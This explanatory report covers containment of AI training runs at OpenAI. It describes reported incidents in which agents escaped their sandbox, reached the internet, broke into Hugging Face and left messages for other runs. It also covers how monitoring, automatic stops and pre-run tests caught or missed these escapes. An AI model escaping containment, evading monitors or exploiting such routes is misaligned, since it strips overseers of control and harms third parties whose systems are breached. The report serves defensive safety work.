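Trying to contact an outside server from inside Irregular's sandbox before the model started would probably have revealed that the internet was on. The test has to run where the agent runs, with the agent's permissions, because a list of firewall rules doesn't show routes that bypass the firewall. It also has to cover more than web requests, because a check that tried only an ordinary web request would have passed in September.

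A test before each run should therefore try to:

- contact a server outside, both directly and through a name lookup
- reach the internet through each service that the agent may use
- leave a message that another run can read
- set off the alarm and the automatic stop

Operators have to repeat the test because the environment changes between runs. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap.

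Passing a test shows only that the tested routes are closed. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, but the agents used flaws that were unknown at the time. The company now has its strongest models attack the training environment continuously, hoping to find such flaws first. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says these models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect, and the models did find ways to escape from virtual machines.

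A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. In its September report, OpenAI treated this as a reason to pause until it had confirmed the repair and carried out more attacks on the system. In October, the company made large-scale attack tests part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead.

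### Pauses and monitoring

OpenAI had already paused some training in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models' internal activity, reasoning and actions. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

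OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July activity through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was a favourable test, since OpenAI had already studied the incident.

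The September run was a better test because the route was new. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and nobody stopped it by hand until about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. The August rule allowed half an hour. Even a prompt stop might have been too late to protect a short secret, because an agent could send one in a single question.

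OpenAI's training had also correctly penalised this behaviour, but the model still did it. The company abandoned further training of that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed frontier training on 1 October. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

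### What outsiders have confirmed

Organisations outside OpenAI have confirmed much of what happened in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The two companies, investigating separately, then found the same credentials. The cloud company Modal confirmed that agents had used a system one of its customers had left exposed, but said its own platform was intact, according to Axios' *Scoop*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the agents' behaviour.

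In the wiki case, the outside researchers had only the public posts and had to infer that the agents came from OpenAI. The company confirmed this after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

Most of the evidence for the rebuilt containment comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company used its own models to attack the boundary, and press reports largely repeat that account. Outside testers with the same models and access to the environment could check whether the routes OpenAI found are closed and look for others.
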